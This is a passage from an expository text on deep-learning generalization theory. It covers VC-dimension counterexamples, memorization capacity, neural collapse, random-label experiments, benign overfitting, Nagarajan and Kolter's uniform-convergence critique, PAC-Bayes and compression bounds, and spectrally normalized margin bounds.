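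The first proof of this bound is for a network with one hidden layer and assumes that the hidden layer's weights are fixed. The theorem for deeper networks drops the assumption but keeps the bound. Its proof uses Cover's formula as the number of labellings the network can produce, because the last layer separates N feature vectors with a hyperplane. But Cover's formula counts the labellings that hyperplanes can produce on one fixed set of points. The feature vectors can change with the labelling, so the network may produce all 2^N labellings even though each arrangement of the vectors allows only a few. The radius-margin bound for deep networks has the same gap.

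### A counterexample with one neuron before the output

Let the inputs be the numbers 1, 2, …, N, and let the last hidden layer have a single neuron, so the theorem gives a VC dimension h of at most 2. The layer before it has N ReLU neurons, which output max(0, x), max(0, x − 1), …, max(0, x − N + 1). The single neuron adds these up with weights a₁, …, a_N and applies ReLU. We want it to output 1 for inputs labelled +1 and 0 for those labelled −1. The output layer then subtracts one half and takes the sign.

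We can find the weights one at a time. At x = 1 only the first neuron is active, and it outputs 1, so a₁ is the value we want there. At x = 2 the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so a₂ is the value we want minus 2a₁. Each further input activates one new neuron with an output of 1, so we can choose its weight to make up the difference between the value we want and the total from the earlier neurons. For the labels +1, −1, +1, −1 the weights are 1, −2, 2, −2, and the single neuron outputs 1, 0, 1, 0.

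This construction works for any labels, so the network shatters all N points. With N = 100, the network has 303 parameters and its VC dimension h is at least 100, compared with 2 for the last layer alone. With the hidden layers fixed, the 100 feature values lie on a line, and a threshold can label them in at most 200 ways. The full network can produce all 2^100 labellings because changing the hidden-layer weights moves the feature values.

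The trick also works in higher dimensions, because the first layer can begin by projecting the data onto a line. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d parameters can fit any labels on N points in d dimensions (cited in Yang and Yang, 2026, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*).

A margin requirement doesn't help. The last feature is always 0 or 1, so for all 2^N labellings R and Δ are both one half and the radius-margin ratio is 1, its lowest possible value.

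### The VC dimension of a whole network

For networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, the answer is known almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with W parameters and L layers satisfies

c · W L log(W/L) ≤ h ≤ C · W L log W

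for some constants c and C. The two sides are of the same order unless L is nearly as large as W, which doesn't happen in practice.

The upper bound uses weight space, as Cover's proof did, with the inputs fixed and the weights as variables. In the first layer, the surfaces where a ReLU neuron switches on or off for some input cut weight space into regions. Within a region, each input activates a fixed set of first-layer neurons, so the inputs to the second layer are polynomials in the weights. The surfaces where these polynomials change sign cut the region further. Warren's lemma limits the number of pieces each region is cut into at each layer, and the product of these limits bounds the total number of regions.

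A weight affects the count at its own layer and every later layer, so parameters near the input raise the upper bound the most. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output, the explicit upper bound is about 3.9 million, and the last layer's 101 parameters account for about 0.04% of it.

The construction behind the lower bound stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. Each input is a pair (i, j), where i runs from 1 to m and j from 1 to n. For any labelling, let a_j be a number whose i-th binary digit is the label of (i, j), and use a₁, …, a_n as weights. Given (i, j), the first layer selects a_j, and the remaining layers read its digits and output the i-th one. The network can therefore shatter all mn pairs with n weights plus the parameters needed to read the digits. By the construction's formula, a network with 13 layers and 11,090 parameters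 shatters 100,000 points, or about nine per parameter.

Depth matters here because a network needs layers to read digits. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a piecewise-linear network with W weights and L layers can tell whether an m-digit binary number is odd or even only if m is at most on the order of L log(W/L), so reading digits can't give a larger lower bound on the VC dimension h. If every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, h is on the order of W log W regardless of depth.

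Earlier results left the role of depth unclear. Goldberg and Jerrum proved an upper bound of order W² on the VC dimension of networks with W weights, and Koiran and Sontag built networks that reach it. But Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir pointed out in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* that the number of layers in those networks grows with W, while in practice it is often a small constant.

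### Memorizing any labels with few parameters

Memorization is a stronger requirement than shattering because the network must be able to fit any labels on any N points, usually provided that no two points are extremely close together. Surprisingly small networks can memorize points in this sense.

*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that three-layer ReLU networks with on the order of √N hidden neurons can memorize most data sets of N points. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020) proves that a network only three neurons wide can do the same with about N^(2/3) parameters. Its theorem covers sigmoid-like activation functions, so the d + 1 claim would limit such a network to a VC dimension of 4.

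*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that ReLU networks can memorize N points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. No piecewise-linear network can do much better, because memorizing N points requires a VC dimension of at least N. A network with W parameters has at most W layers, so its VC dimension is at most of order W², again up to logarithmic factors.

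Yang and Yang showed that to memorize the labels of N points with typical separations, a network's width times its depth has to be about √N, which is 245 for 60,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their network projects the inputs onto a line, sorts them into blocks, and stores each block's positions and labels as two long binary numbers. Given an input, it finds the right block, reads the digits back and returns the label whose position matches.

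N arbitrary yes/no labels contain N bits of information, so √N parameters must hold about √N bits each to memorize them, as Vardi and colleagues prove. Real networks store parameters in 32 bits or fewer. W parameters of 32 bits have at most 2^(32W) settings, so h is at most 32W at any depth. Memorizing 60,000 arbitrary labels therefore takes at least 1,875 parameters, which is still far fewer than most networks have.

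### What training does to the features

Ordinary training, which does not deliberately encode labels in binary digits, can also produce features with a very small radius-margin ratio. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes this effect, called neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the training error has reached zero.

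*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) defines neural collapse by four limits. First, the feature vectors of each class shrink to their average. Second, the K class averages move to equal distances from their common centre, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from that centre, approaches −1/(K − 1). For ten classes, that angle is about 96 degrees. Third, the last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average. Fourth, the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the input's feature vector.

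The second limit describes the regular simplex, the extremal arrangement in the proof of Vapnik's theorem. By the formula in that proof, the strip between one corner and the rest has width K/(K − 1) when R = 1. For K = 10 the width is 10/9, so Δ is 5/9, the ratio R²/Δ² is 3.24 and the bound is h ≤ 5. For any K the ratio is 4(1 − 1/K)², which is always below 4, so the bound never exceeds 5. The strip is narrower when five of the ten classes are separated from the other five, but the ratio is still only 9.

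*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains why training tends towards this arrangement. Its model treats the feature vectors as free variables and minimizes the usual loss plus penalties on the squared norms of the weights and features. If the classes are equally large and d is at least K, every global minimum is a simplex of this kind. If d is larger than K, there are no other local minima where training could get stuck. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) proposed a similar model earlier. Neither model includes the inputs, so the simplex is the best arrangement for any labels, including meaningless ones.

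### Collapse with random labels

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reports an experiment that replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and a four-layer fully connected network, both at several widths. The wide networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and their features collapsed. Wider networks had lower training error and stronger collapse.

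A network trained on random labels can't do better than chance on new images, which means a true error of 90%. Yet with full collapse its ratio is 3.24, the same as for a network trained on the true labels. (The experiment measured the collapse and not the ratio, and real networks only approach the limit.)

The margin bounds can be false if we ignore the fixed-features condition. Consider a classifier that decides whether an image carries one particular label. With h = 5 and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the VC bound limits its true error to 3.4%, and the Rademacher margin bound limits it to about 3%. But if the labels are random, each image has a one in ten chance of carrying that label, so no classifier can have a true error below 10%.

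The collapsed training features look the same for true and random labels. Any valid bound on test error that depends only on these features and N must therefore be at least 90% for a ten-class network trained on random labels, and so also for one trained on true labels. A useful bound for the whole network must take the earlier layers into account.

There is also evidence from training on true labels that collapse does not determine test accuracy. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, ResNet-18 collapsed under three different training algorithms but reached notably different test accuracies. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that ResNet-18 did as well on CIFAR-10 when an extra term in the loss suppressed the collapse. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that training a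 three-layer network leads to collapse with a small training loss, but their proof that the test loss also vanishes assumes well-separated data.

Many networks never collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 trained on two image data sets or in the language model BERT trained on two text data sets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. So the ratio of 3.24 is an extreme case, but networks that do not reach it have still fitted their features to the training labels.

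The features of test images are more informative. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on pairs of classes from four image data sets, after assigning random labels to between 2.5% and 40% of the training images. The more the networks memorized these labels, the more the features of test images spread out within each class. With the usual loss, the spread grew roughly in proportion to memorization until memorization was high. But if we have labelled test images, we can measure the error directly and don't need a bound.

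### Linear classifiers on frozen features

The bound does apply if the earlier layers don't depend on the labels. Suppose we freeze a network trained on other data and train only a new last layer on N new labelled examples. The feature map is then fixed, like a kernel chosen in advance, so every hyperplane bound in the earlier sections holds.

Last-layer retraining also meets this condition if it refits the last layer of a trained network on held-out examples. Fine-tuning the whole network on those examples violates it.

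Suppose a frozen network computes 768 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and a linear classifier uses them to decide whether a photograph shows an animal. The classifier's VC dimension is 769, and the VC bound puts its true error at most 7.4 percentage points above its training error. If most examples have a margin of at least a tenth of the radius, the Rademacher bound gives 1.9 points above the margin loss. When 5% of the examples miss the margin, the 2025 theorem of Larsen and Schalburg gives roughly 0.5 points times an unknown constant.

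With frozen features, fitting the labels is also evidence of learning again, because by Cover's count a linear classifier on 768 features can usually fit random labels only up to about 1,500 examples.

The margin depends on whether the new classes form tight, well-separated clusters in the pretrained features. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) measures this clustering by comparing the variance within each class with the distance between the class averages.

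For all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, guarantees are much weaker. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) computes upper bounds on the true error of 30 published ImageNet models without modifying them. Four of them are linear classifiers on frozen features from networks trained on Instagram photographs. Their test errors are between 14.3% and 18.1%, while one version of the bound guarantees true errors of at most 46.6% to 51.6%, depending on the model. This version, which is not a margin bound, equals the training error plus 36.65 points for all four models, so feature quality affects it only through the training error.

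Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, give a margin bound for the last layer in which each class k has its own target margin γ_k:

true error ≤ (margin loss)/ln 2 + (4√2 ΛK/√N) √(r₁²/γ₁² + … + r_K²/γ_K²) + a term of order 1/√N

Here r_k² is the average squared length of the feature vectors of class k, and Λ is an upper bound on the length of each class's weight vector in the last layer. The margin loss is the softmax loss computed after dividing an example's outputs by the margin of its class.

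This bound gives no useful guarantee for ImageNet. The gap between two outputs can't exceed 2Λ times the length of the feature vector, so typical examples can meet the margin γ_k only if it is at most about 2Λr_k. With 1,000 classes of similar size, the middle term is then at least 79, or 7,900%.

But the bound can still guide the choice of margins. For a fixed average margin, the middle term is smallest when γ_k is proportional to r_k^(2/3), so classes with longer and more scattered feature vectors get wider margins. Zhu and colleagues use these margins in the training loss. They tested it on frozen features from MoCo v2, a method that learns from images without labels, and sorted the ImageNet classes into thirds by accuracy:

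| | Usual loss | With class margins |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Easiest third | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Middle third | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Hardest third | 50.7% | 52.7% |

The gain from class-specific margins is modest but larger than the sampling error, and the hardest classes gained the most. It comes from the differences between the margins. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 with the same margin for every class, accuracy went from 70.9% to 70.6%, compared with 72.8% for class-specific margins. It makes sense that a shared margin didn't help, because dividing all outputs by one number only changes the scale of the last layer's weights.

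Even these frozen features don't strictly meet the condition for a guarantee, because MoCo v2 learned them from ImageNet's own training images. The features are independent of the labels but not of the images, so the classes may be easier to separate on those images than on new ones.

A similar argument covers some networks that are not completely frozen. Low-rank adaptation keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains a small update to its weight matrices. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) bounds the generalization gap for one such update when its size is limited in advance. The bound depends on that limit and on the most that a matrix of randomly signed frozen features can stretch a vector, but not on the number of entries in the updated matrix. If the updated matrix has a single row, this maximum stretch is the length of the signed sum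 in the Rademacher argument, as for an ordinary linear classifier.

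## Classical capacity bounds and overparameterised networks

Classical bounds give useful guarantees for frozen features because only the last layer learns from the labels. When every layer learns, the bound has to cover the whole network, which is usually overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than there are training examples. Such networks often do well on new data, which classical bounds do not easily explain.

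### Size

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about W = 25.6 million parameters in L = 50 layers. The VC dimension h of a network is on the order of W L log W, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ for ResNet-50, up to a constant. ImageNet has N = 1.28 million training images, so h is around 17,000 times N. The confidence term in the VC bound drops below one half only once N reaches about 20h, which would take more than 400 billion images.

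That formula allows weights of unlimited precision. With 32-bit weights, h is at most 32W, or about 820 million, which is still 640 times the number of images.

The bound also gives the wrong trend with network size. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, point out that complexity bounds favour the smallest model that fits the data, whereas deeper and wider networks often do better in practice.

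A large VC bound does not prove that a large network must generalise poorly, because the bound covers the worst network that the architecture can represent. Training may only ever find simple networks, in which case the relevant class would be much smaller than the architecture allows and its capacity might be modest.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by replacing the label of every training image with a random one. They then trained the same networks with the same settings. These are their results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation:

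| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

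On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted images made of noise.

A bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture, the training method and N is the same for true and random labels. On CIFAR-10 it must be at least about 90 percentage points, because networks can fit random training labels perfectly but then get only about 10% test accuracy. The VC dimension therefore cannot explain why these networks generalize well on true labels, and neither can the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which must be close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much the trained network can change when one training example changes,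 because its definition does not depend on the labels.

The random-label result also rules out the idea that training only finds simple networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks training can reach formed a simple class, each one's training error would be close to its true error. True error on random labels is high, so training error would have been high too, but it was almost zero.

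Explicit regularisation doesn't fully explain why overparameterised networks generalise. Inception v3 reached 77.8% test accuracy on ImageNet with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and still reached 59.8% with none of them. When trained on random labels with dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.2% of them.

However, the experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the trained network, such as the size of its weights, because these can differ between true and random labels. Zhang and colleagues also doubted these measures. They fitted a kernel classifier exactly to the MNIST digits without regularisation and got a test error of 1.2%. A wavelet transform of the images cut the error to 0.6%, but the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. This is weaker evidence against such measures than it seems, because the transform also changes the radius of the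 data, and the radius-margin ratio depends on both the radius and the length of the weight vector.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the classical picture, test error first falls as a model grows and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) describes a different pattern, double descent, in which the error peaks around the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further.

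Linear regression shows the peak clearly. Suppose each label is a number, y = w*·x plus random noise of variance σ², and the inputs x have a Gaussian distribution. No rule can have an average squared error below σ², because the noise is unpredictable. If d is less than N − 1, ordinary least squares has an average error of σ²(N−1)/(N−d−1). If d is greater than N, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Zhou and colleagues show that even the best of these has an average error of σ²(d−1)/(d−1−N) when d exceeds N + 1. For N = 100 and σ² = 1:

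| Features d | Average squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 |

The first descent is missing because the formula assumes that even the smallest model includes every useful feature. Near d = N, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the noise, and doing so requires extreme weights. With many more features than examples, it can fit the noise with little effect on its other predictions.

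Finding the best exact fit requires knowing w*, but Zhou and colleagues also analyse a case where a practical method does well. Each input has a few signal features of variance 1, which determine the label up to noise, and a very large number J of junk features, each with variance λ/J. The method picks the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, finds the same vector.

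The calculation takes three steps:

1. Write X for the matrix whose N rows are the training inputs and Y for the column of labels. The shortest exact fit is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y.
2. XXᵀ contains the dot products between training inputs. As J grows, the junk parts of different inputs become orthogonal and each has squared length λ. The junk therefore adds λ to every diagonal entry and nothing elsewhere.
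3. The weights on the signal features become X_Sᵀ(X_SX_Sᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y, where X_S is the signal part of X and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ on the squared weights. The junk part of a new input is nearly orthogonal to the junk parts of all the training inputs, so the junk weights hardly affect its prediction.

The method therefore fits the training data exactly, including the noise, but predicts like a regularised model without the junk features. For example, with one signal feature of true weight 1, noise variance 1, N = 100 and λ = 10, the learned weight is about 0.91 on average. The squared error on new data is about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. As N grows, the error on new data tends to the noise variance σ² if λ grows more slowly than N.

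This is an example of benign overfitting. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, quote general conditions for it from Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler. For the junk features, these conditions reduce to having far fewer signal features than examples, far more junk features than examples, and a λ that is small compared with N. So exact fitting isn't always harmless. If d is only a fixed multiple of N, the formula in the table implies that no exact fit can reach σ², however much data we collect.

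Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, propose a similar account for neural networks. They split the possible changes in a network's training outputs into a signal channel, the directions in which training reduces the loss, and a reservoir, the directions in which it doesn't. They prove that errors in the reservoir can't affect any test prediction. This result covers only noise that training leaves unfitted. Directions in which training made little progress can still have a small effect, which their results bound.

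### A linear classifier with a vacuous uniform bound

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a case in which the classical bounds fail even when applied only to the networks that training produces on one kind of data.

Each input in the example has a short signal part and a noise part with D coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of training examples N. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. The noise coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 32/D. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step that raises y(w·x) on every training example. Its weights are then 2Nu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

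Take N = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The output multiplied by the true label, y(w·x), has two parts:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets about 0.004% of new examples wrong and every training example right. Each training example's noise vector is part of the weights, which adds 32 to that example's score for the correct label. For the same reason, the classifier gets every example wrong in a copy of the training set with the sign of the noise reversed.

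A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share δ of unlikely training sets, but on each remaining set, every classifier in the class must have an error within the bound of its true error. Because the noise is symmetric, reversing it in a training set gives a copy that is as likely as the original. If δ is at most one quarter, a set and its reversed copy both remain at least half the time. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on the copy, so the bound must be close to 100%. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny true errors.

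The margin bounds fail here too. The inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 6/√N, roughly the widest possible on these data. The radius-margin ratio is therefore about 0.89N, nearly as large as for a Gaussian kernel that memorises its inputs. The complexity term of the Rademacher bound is about 189% for every N.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on up to about 65,000 points. The test error fell as the number of training points grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting data set was as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have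 small distortions around the training points.

Measurements of weight size had led them to these examples. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, one image at a time, until it classified 99% of the training images with an output margin of at least 10. The test error fell as N^−0.43, but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as N^0.4. Two published bounds that depend on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as N^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error therefore fell by nearly two thirds while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches, so the effect depends partly on training settings.

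In a later thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan considered a simpler cause, that the margins might be distorted only around the training data, but found no strong evidence for it.

### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Nagarajan and Kolter's result is narrower than a LessWrong post suggests by calling it *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*. It concerns constructed examples and two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error in both directions. In the example, the gap is in the harmless direction, because the classifier has a high error on a strange data set and a low true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a one-sided bound, but note that existing methods in effect prove two-sided ones.

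Negrea and colleagues apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained classifier. For any stand-in Q, the generalization gap of the trained classifier is the sum of three differences:

- the true error of the trained classifier minus that of Q
- the true error of Q minus its training error
- the training error of Q minus that of the trained classifier

Uniform convergence only has to control the second difference. A good stand-in discards the details that the classifier learned from its training set, so it makes more mistakes on that set but has a smaller gap between training and test error.

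They illustrate this with strings of bits, where the label depends on whether at most half the bits are 1. Their classifier follows the correct rule except on the exact opposite of a training string. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, it misclassifies an entire data set that is as likely as the training set. The stand-in replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits. For 10,000 strings of 100 bits, replacing 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.01% on the original classifier's expected gap. The example is artificial, since the correct rule is built into the classifier, but it shows that a proof based on uniform convergence can still work when the uniform bound for the classifier itself is vacuous.

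They do the same for linear regression, with a stand-in that fits the labels with the noise removed. Uniform convergence explains only part of this result, and the effect of the noise needs a separate calculation. The original version claimed slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett et al., but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem requires the same conditions.

Zhou and colleagues keep the original predictor but change the class of models the bound covers. They first confirm that the usual approach fails in the junk-features case. Among all weight vectors no longer than the shortest one that fits the data exactly, the largest gap between training and true error grows without limit. Any two-sided bound that covers the method's typical outputs is at least 3σ², although the true gap is only σ². The argument again uses a reversed data set. A model that fits the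 noise when the signs of the junk features are reversed predicts the noise with the wrong sign on the original data. Its predictions are off by twice the noise, so its squared error on the original sample is 4σ², while its true error is σ².

Among weight vectors that fit the training data exactly and are at most α times as long as the shortest such vector, the largest true error tends to α²σ². For α = 1 this is the best possible error, and for a weight vector 10% longer than the shortest, the error is at most 21% higher in the limit. Neither a short length nor an exact fit is enough on its own to guarantee low error.

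This approach is difficult because it needs very tight constants. This result requires a factor of exactly 1, whereas an earlier bound of the same kind had a factor of 200,000 (ln N)³. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to arbitrary classes of linear predictors and recovered the known result on benign overfitting, but only for Gaussian data. Uniform convergence can therefore explain why some models that fit noise still generalise, but these proofs cover linear regression, not deep networks.

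For deep networks, a related line of work restricts the class to the weights that training visits. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these bounds have the form

largest gap on the visited set ≲ √[ (complexity of the set + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

The middle term accounts for choosing the class after seeing the data, which also undermined the simple use of Vapnik's theorem. Nobody can compute this term for practical training methods, so recent versions of the bound replace it with an assumption that changing a few training examples barely changes the path of training.

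### Limits on tight bounds

A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that no bound based only on the training set and the trained classifier, such as a margin bound, can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models.

A bound that depends only on the training set and the network can't be close to the true error for every possible labelling of the remaining inputs. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and a network has fitted the labels of 1,000 of them. Its true error is zero if it is also right on all the others, but about 50% if their labels are coin tosses. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is too.

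A bound could also use information about the training method, but the same work proves that if the method is accurate on certain sources of data, no bound can be uniformly tight for it. The result therefore covers the methods we care about, which are those that learn well.

These theorems allow a bound that is tight on data met in practice, such as photographs, but any such bound must either assume that some data sources are more plausible than others or be loose for the implausible ones.

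### Weighting solutions instead of counting them

One way to build in such an assumption is to give different classifiers different weights. The union bound for m classifiers divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among them. We can instead choose a weight P(f) for each classifier f before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and give f the share δP(f). With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

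true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) ]

The class may contain classifiers that fit any labels, because only the weight of the classifier that training selects matters. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that classical tools of this kind are enough to explain why overparameterised networks generalize.

File compression is a natural way to assign the weights, since a classifier that a fixed code describes in C bits can be given weight 2^−C. A ResNet-50 with 32-bit parameters takes about 820 million bits, so the bound on its generalisation gap on ImageNet is at most 1,490 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 50 points would require compressing the network to about 920,000 bits (115 kilobytes), nearly 900 times smaller.

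This also resolves the puzzle of random labels. Anyone with the images and a network that fits their labels can recover the labels, so the network's description must be at least as long as a description of the labels. For 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, that takes about 12.8 million bits. The bound is then at least 186%, as it should be for a network that can only guess on new images. With true labels, the network may have a much shorter description, which would make the bound much smaller.

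PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a classifier that picks its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. He and Tao give the form

average true error ≤ average training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N−1)) ]

where P is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which makes the divergence smaller.

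In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) credit Dziugaite and Roy with making this practical for deep networks in 2017 by training Q to minimise the bound. But the resulting guarantee applies to the randomised network. Nagarajan and Kolter, presenting their work on the Locus Lab blog (2019), point out that other small bounds hold only for compressed and retrained networks, while bounds on the original networks were large.

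Lotfi and others published the tightest compression bounds of this type in 2022 and argued that they can explain generalization. Zhang and Louis examined why these bounds are tight. Compressing the network raises its training error, which grows with the number of training examples N until it tracks the compressed network's test error. The bound's complexity term, a KL divergence, barely changes with N on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Much of the bound's agreement with the test error therefore comes from the compressed network's training error, and the complexity term doesn't capture how the difficulty of learning changes with N.

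The 2025 bounds on published ImageNet models described in the previous section need no compression or retraining. They are far from vacuous for a problem with 1,000 classes, but for the four classifiers on frozen features they are about three times the measured errors.

Zhang and Louis prefer Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound, which assigns probabilities to the functions a network can compute instead of to its individual parameters. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. If P is the distribution of random networks and Q is P restricted to networks that fit the data, then Q has zero training error and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p). With 10,000 examples and two classes, p is typically at most about 2^−10,000 for random labels, which makes the bound on the error at least 59%. A p of about 2^−1,140 would guarantee an error of at most 20%, so even an extremely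 small p can give a useful bound.

In tests with ResNet-50 on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was close to the test error, ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty and captured how fast the error fell with N. It also rose smoothly as more of the labels were corrupted. However, the estimate of p relies on approximating the network with a Gaussian process, which describes very wide networks whose features don't change during training. The bound therefore can't reflect what a network gains by learning its features, or any difference between training methods.

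## Margin and weight-norm bounds for whole networks

The random-label experiments rule out bounds that depend only on the architecture, but a bound can also depend on the weights that training finds. Peter Bartlett argued in a 1996 conference paper and a longer 1998 journal article that the size of a network's weights matters more for generalization than their number. He considered networks with one hidden layer of neurons with bounded activations, such as tanh. If the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to at most A, the true error exceeds an estimate from the training data by at most the order of A³√(ln d / N), ignoring further logarithms. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden neurons, but the limit A also applies to the output neuron, so a wider network needs smaller output weights on average.

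### From a hyperplane to a network

For a linear classifier, the margin bounds depend on R/Δ. If γ is the smallest value of y(w·x) on the training data, then Δ = γ/‖w‖, so the ratio is R‖w‖/γ, the input radius times the weight norm, divided by the output margin.

In a network, R stays the same, and the output margin γ becomes the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The measure of weight size must now cover every layer. The spectral norm s of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Moving the input of an L-layer network therefore moves its output by at most s₁s₂…s_L times as much. If the network has a single output, an input with output margin γ is at least γ/(s₁…s_L) from the decision boundary. Substituting this distance for Δ turns the radius-margin ratio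 into R²(s₁…s_L)²/γ².

The margin must be divided by the size of the weights, because multiplying the last layer by 1,000 multiplies every output margin by 1,000 without changing any decision. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that a bound using the raw margin could not be valid, since rescaling alone would shrink the bound.

This substitution is only an analogy. A proof has to account for hidden layers that depend on the labels, which the earlier radius-margin bound for deep networks did not do.

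### The spectrally normalized bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, gave such a proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the weights and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ margin loss + O( rS ln H / (γ√N) + √(ln(1/δ)/N) )

S = s₁…s_L × [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

where O hides constants and further logarithms, and

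- the margin loss is the fraction of training examples with an output margin of at most γ
- r is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, which is at most R
- s_i is the spectral norm of layer i
- b_i is the sum, over the neurons in layer i, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors
- H is the largest number of units in any layer, counting inputs and outputs.

The formula assumes ReLU or another activation function with a slope of at most 1. One can also measure b_i from a reference matrix fixed in advance. For residual networks, the identity matrix is a sensible choice, because b_i then measures how far layer i is from passing its input through unchanged.

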